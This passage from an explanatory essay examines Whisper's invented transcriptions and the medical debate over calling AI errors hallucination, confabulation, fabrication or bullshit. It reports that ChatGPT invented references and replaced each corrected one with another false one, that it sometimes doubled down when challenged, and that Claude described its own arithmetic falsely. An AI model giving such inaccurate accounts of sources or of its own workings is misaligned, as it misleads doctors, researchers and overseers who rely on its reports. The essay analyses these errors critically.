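| Larger change, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| Larger change, without them | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |

The last model is the best of the five by the first column alone, but it misses seven in ten of the phrases that somebody actually spoke. It has learned suppression, writing less whatever the recording contains. The spoken phrases taught discrimination, the ability to tell whether a recording contains the words.

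A recogniser might score each recording for how likely it is to contain speech, and write text only when the score is above a limit. Raising the limit reduces both invented text and recognised speech. To reduce invented text while recognising more speech, training has to move the scores for speech and noise further apart. A test that measures only invented text cannot distinguish these two changes, just as a hallucination rate of 1% cannot distinguish a careful chatbot from one that declines to answer nearly every question.

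The two pairs in the table are also the only ones in which training with the spoken phrases increased how much text the model wrote on recordings without speech. In the other 31 pairs, it reduced the amount. In the 30 pairs where both models kept English word errors to 4.0% or less, training without the phrases barely reduced how often Whisper wrote words on these recordings. The models trained this way still did so on 80% to 98% of them, and their recovery of spoken phrases fell to between 54% and 60%. The best version's English word error rate is just above 4.0%. Of the models trained with spoken phrases that stayed within that limit, the one that wrote words least often still did so on 61.1% of the recordings.

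The 99.9% for the original model also needs caution, because Zolkepli collected these recordings because Whisper had failed on them. The figure therefore does not measure how often Whisper fails in general, and almost any change to the model would lower the rate. The comparison within each pair is fairer. The silent clips were not selected this way, but there were only 42, so each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points.

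It is also unclear why the spoken phrases helped. Adding them reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77% to 47% and added speech in dozens of languages. Zolkepli regards the new balance as part of the method, but he did not test whether an equal number of ordinary sentences would have worked as well. The phrases in the recovery test used the same kind of synthetic voices as those in training, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the voices.

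Wang and colleagues retrained three attention heads using only noise, and Whisper's errors on clear English speech hardly rose. This may not contradict Zolkepli's findings, because English often stayed accurate in his experiment too, while other languages and short phrases got worse. A test on clear English could therefore miss the damage. The two studies' results also differ on which parts of the network matter. When Zolkepli retrained only the attention components on data that included the spoken phrases, Whisper still wrote words for at least 76% of the recordings. Also retraining the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, made it write words less often in all 15 comparisons.

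A remedy of this kind could have come from psychiatry, though more likely from the experiments in which people learned to expect a tone with a checkerboard than from CBT. If Whisper has learned to expect "thanks for watching" whenever there is music, it needs training examples of music without the words. It also needs examples in which somebody says them, so that it still recognises them. Zolkepli arrived at this remedy from an engineering problem, when he saw that the quietest model in his tests was also deleting speech.

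## Whether the choice of word matters

Zolkepli's recordings would have improved Whisper just as much whatever people called its errors. But a poorly chosen word may lead readers to misunderstand the errors, think worse of patients who hallucinate, or believe that a machine has experiences. Psychiatrists and other doctors raised these objections in medical journals in 2023, but disagreed about which word to use instead.

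### The objections of 2023

The first came in May, when Østergaard and Nielbo's *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations* (2023), published in Schizophrenia Bulletin, criticised an article on medical uses of GPT-4 for repeating the term. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they find "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising. They prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", which they expect to help researchers understand how errors arise. Those labels describe faulty reasoning, so they suit an answer that does not follow from the question but are less useful for an invented birthday, which contains no visible reasoning.

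The argument appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. The internist Teva Brender had used "hallucination" in an article about chatbots in medical practice. According to AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton replied that "confabulation" is closer to clinical usage and avoids "further stigmatization of both AI and persons who experience hallucinations". His example was a chatbot citing nonexistent references.

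Brender agreed to give up "hallucination" but did not accept "confabulation" as its replacement. He wrote that confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and that talk of intention implies goals, so the word makes software seem alive and raises the question of sentience. This objection is a little strained, because saying that ChatGPT has no intention to deceive doesn't imply that it has other intentions. Brender could have made a stronger case by objecting to "false memory", since a memory has to belong to somebody who remembers.

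The reply persuaded Thornton's group anyway. About three weeks later, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, withdrew "confabulation" and proposed "AI misinformation". They argue that people without technical knowledge understand the new term, and that it doesn't stigmatise patients or make software seem alive. But the term is too broad to identify the error. A chatbot that accurately repeats a false claim from a website also spreads misinformation, although it has invented nothing.

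Hatem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for the right word, and it answered "misinformation". Østergaard and Nielbo had asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives. Both answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot's account of itself can be false, as Claude's description of its own arithmetic was, and its vocabulary comes from what people have written.

In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal Schizophrenia, Emsley (2023) objected only that the term was inaccurate and did not mention stigma. Emsley had asked ChatGPT which brain regions to examine in a study of antipsychotic drugs. It suggested the thalamus and supplied five references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and Emsley could not trace three of the other four. When told to check an incorrect reference, ChatGPT apologised and gave another, which was also wrong, as was the next. It also misreported genuine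 papers, including Emsley's own.

Emsley argues that hallucinations are false perceptions, whereas what ChatGPT produced were "fabrications and falsifications". The terms come from the American rules on research misconduct, which define fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them. Emsley would accept "confabulations" if one assumes no malicious intent. The editorial ends by comparing ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, or pathological lying, and so replaces one psychiatric comparison with another.

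### Harm to patients

Hatem and colleagues think "hallucination" stigmatises AI systems as well as patients. Other critics think it is too kind to the systems. Emsley calls the usage charitable. The psychiatrist Muhamad Aly Rifai, in KevinMD's *AI isn’t hallucinating, it’s fabricating—and that’s a problem* (2025), considers it a dangerous euphemism that plays down errors in medicine and law. Hatem and colleagues' worry about stigmatising software is also hard to reconcile with their wish not to attribute lifelike qualities to it. Their concern for patients is more serious, and Rifai shares it, arguing that the word trivialises real psychiatric conditions.

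Hatem and colleagues do not explain how the harm would come about, but it could come from the difference between the word's two meanings. A person who says "I hear a voice" when nobody is speaking may be reporting an experience honestly and accurately. In AI usage, "hallucinate" means to state a falsehood confidently. Someone who learned the word from news about chatbots might therefore suppose that people who hallucinate make things up, and distrust what they say about other matters, such as a symptom or a crime. That would be especially unfair to the many people who hear voices and know that nobody is there.

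The size of this effect is uncertain. "Hallucination" was an everyday word long before chatbots, associated with things like fever and drugs, so the new usage may add little to existing prejudice. Thornton plausibly argues that language can shape public attitudes, but Hatem and colleagues offer no measurements of attitudes towards patients.

The same argument applies to "confabulation", which is used of people with dementia, brain injury and Korsakoff's syndrome. Outsiders already mistake some of these patients for liars, and may also blame people with Korsakoff's syndrome for their drinking. If newspapers began to report that a chatbot had confabulated a court case, the word could acquire the same bad associations. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t Hallucinating. It’s Bullshitting* (2023) made the related point that in medicine both terms refer to the results of an apparent malfunction in a person's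 senses or thinking. Yet in the exchange that AuntMinnie describes, neither Thornton nor Brender mentions patients who confabulate.

Sui and colleagues defend "confabulation" as more neutral and more considerate towards people with mental disorders. They cite Emsley's editorial in support, but it does not discuss this. They also point out that healthy people confabulate when they reconstruct everyday memories, so the word need not suggest illness. But healthy people also hallucinate, as Baumeister and colleagues' review of voice-hearers showed, so this argument does not favour either word.

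A more important difference is that few people know the word "confabulation". Smith and colleagues counted this as a disadvantage, but it also means the new usage has less prejudice to reinforce. But many readers would first meet the word in a story about chatbots, and might remember that story when a doctor later used the word to describe a relative. Patients who confabulate do not recognise their accounts as false, so they are unlikely to complain about the comparison. The stigma argument is therefore a reason to avoid both words, but only a weak reason to replace one with the other.

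### Words that are not diagnoses

"Fabrication" is the most popular alternative among researchers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40% of researchers preferred it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes what appears to be the same study as an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners. The audit found that researchers' definitions of "hallucination" drift and differ from how the people affected experience it.

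The main advantage of "fabrication" is that people understand it without a medical dictionary. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions, lists several that already explain "hallucination" as fabrication, for instance as a system's tendency to "convincingly fabricate information". One can also say that a chatbot fabricated a dissertation title and that Whisper fabricated a sentence without raising the question of whether a machine perceives or remembers.

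"Fabrication" has two drawbacks. In ordinary use, it implies that the person knows the thing is made up. It also suggests wrongdoing, and Emsley chose it because it names a kind of misconduct, although the review includes a case for "fact fabrication" as free of negative connotations. A writer can define the word to exclude intent, but readers of a headline will not see the definition. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* takes this approach, defining "fabrication" as the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and adding that it implies no human-like intent to deceive.

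The other drawback is that "fabrication" covers only some of the errors. Emsley cites a study of 115 references in medical articles that ChatGPT wrote, in which 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate. So about half of the faulty references were not fabrications. The figures come from a 2023 chatbot and do not describe current ones, but the two kinds of error are still distinct. A summary that gives the wrong year for a vaccine's approval, for example, misreports a real document, which Emsley would call falsification.

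Another candidate is "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed it in a 2024 paper and defended it in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They contrast a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there because his eyesight, which normally shows him the world, has failed. They argue that ChatGPT's only goal is to produce humanlike text, so nothing special has gone wrong when the text is false. Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining supports this point.

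For the same reason, "bullshit" doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things", so a hospital that wanted to count the false statements in a chatbot's summaries would need another name for them. It is also doubtful whether something that cannot care about truth is indifferent to it in Frankfurt's sense, since a pocket calculator cannot care either and nobody calls its sums bullshit.

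Later research also weakens one of their premises, that there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with known and unknown names suggest such a connection, although they don't show that a model cares about truth. "Bullshit" fits Whisper even less well, because its developers trained it to match a recording.

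Another reason Hicks, Humphries and Slater give for changing the word is that people who attribute agency to a program may stop blaming those who built it or used it carelessly. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* agrees that "hallucination" helps developers escape blame, and suggests "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication" instead. But "model confabulation" attributes the fault to the model just as "hallucination" does. Naming the company does more to assign responsibility than changing the noun. "The company sold a chatbot that invents references" makes clear who is responsible, and would be just as clear with "hallucinates" in place of "invents".

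Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, call such terms "mental metaphors" because they describe a chatbot's mistakes in words for human perception, thought or action. The simplest way to avoid a metaphor is to say the model made an error, as the computer scientist Usama Fayyad suggests in Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*. This is often best in a single report, particularly if the writer says what the error was. But "error" is too broad as a general term, since it also covers misheard words and wrong sums.

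### Keeping "hallucination"

The best reason to keep "hallucination" is that people already know the word. AuntMinnie reports that academics and the public commonly understand it as a name for the nonsensical text that chatbots sometimes produce. Researchers also use it to find one another's work. Kim and colleagues' search of paper titles would have missed a paper with only "fabrication" in its title. They keep "hallucination" as their general term.

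But people can recognise a word without agreeing on its meaning. The definitions in *AI Hallucinations* range from "unpredictable outputs" to a confident response that the training data do not justify. An unexpected but correct answer would meet the first definition. According to Kim and colleagues, the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

A new name would not solve this problem. Researchers already define "confabulation" in contradictory ways, although far fewer of them use that word than use "hallucination". Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that precise categories help more than a better general term would, and their results would be the same whatever the categories were called.

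### The use of "confabulation" in medicine and government

Some medical writers have continued to argue for "confabulation" since Thornton's group abandoned it. In November 2025, NEJM AI (2025) announced a Perspective arguing that "hallucination" implies conscious perception and that language models' errors are closer to confabulation. Vannacci (2026) probably had this article in mind in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the same journal. Vannacci agrees that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception, and calls "confabulation" a "better-calibrated" borrowing. Vannacci also distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation, a distinction meant to be useful in clinics.

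If the terms follow psychiatric usage, a delusional confabulation would be one that the speaker defends against the evidence, as Schnider's patient insisted that he was in Bordeaux. An ordinary one would be easier to correct. A doctor could then test a chatbot by pointing out its mistake and seeing whether it withdraws the claim. But when Emsley corrected ChatGPT, it withdrew each false reference at once and supplied another false one, so its errors would count as ordinary even though the corrections did not help. Emsley also cites a study in which ChatGPT tended to "double down" when challenged, so the same system might fall into either category.

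The new label also has a drawback for patients. Delusions are a central symptom of psychosis, so a doctor who speaks of a chatbot's "delusional confabulation" brings back the association with psychotic illness that Thornton hoped to avoid.

In its 2024 generative AI profile, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses "confabulation" as the name of one of twelve risk categories and mentions "hallucination" and "fabrication" only as colloquial terms. The category covers false content that a system presents confidently, including output that departs from the input, so an invented sentence in a Whisper transcript would count too. De Boer and colleagues also use "confabulation" for a chatbot's errors, but unlike the institute, they reserve "hallucination" for speech recognisers.

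This choice has not settled usage in the industry. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were still publishing "hallucination rates".

### Whether the name changes what users do

Much of this debate assumes that a different word would lead people to trust chatbots less, check them more or blame the right party. Experiments that compare the terms directly are hard to find, and the closest studies changed something other than the term. *The System Hallucination Scale* argues that researchers have measured how often models hallucinate but have largely neglected how users interpret these errors.

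*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine's answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Wording can therefore affect how much people rely on a system. But a name such as "hallucination" is likely to have a smaller effect, because people learn it beforehand and it doesn't identify which answers to doubt, whereas the phrases in the experiment accompanied particular answers while participants were deciding.

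*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) comes closer, because it studied how a warning affects the way people perceive false answers from language models. Researchers could adapt that design to compare the names. Everyone would see the same mix of true and false answers, but different groups would be warned that the system may "hallucinate", "confabulate", "fabricate" or "make errors". The researchers would record agreement with true and false answers separately, because a word that made people distrust everything would be of little use. They could also count how often participants looked up an answer, and ask them who was to blame for a mistake.

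Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 50% of people accept a false answer after a warning with one word and 45% after a warning with another. If each person judges one answer, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

or more than 6,000 people for four words. Giving each person several questions would reduce this number, but a small study that found no difference would still be weak evidence that the words are equivalent.

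The stigma argument needs a different experiment because the people at risk are patients, not chatbot users. Participants could read versions of a news story about a chatbot's false citation that differ only in the word used for the error, then judge how much they would believe a person who hears voices or a person with dementia. Asking about both would show whether "confabulation" reduces the harm or moves it from one group to the other.
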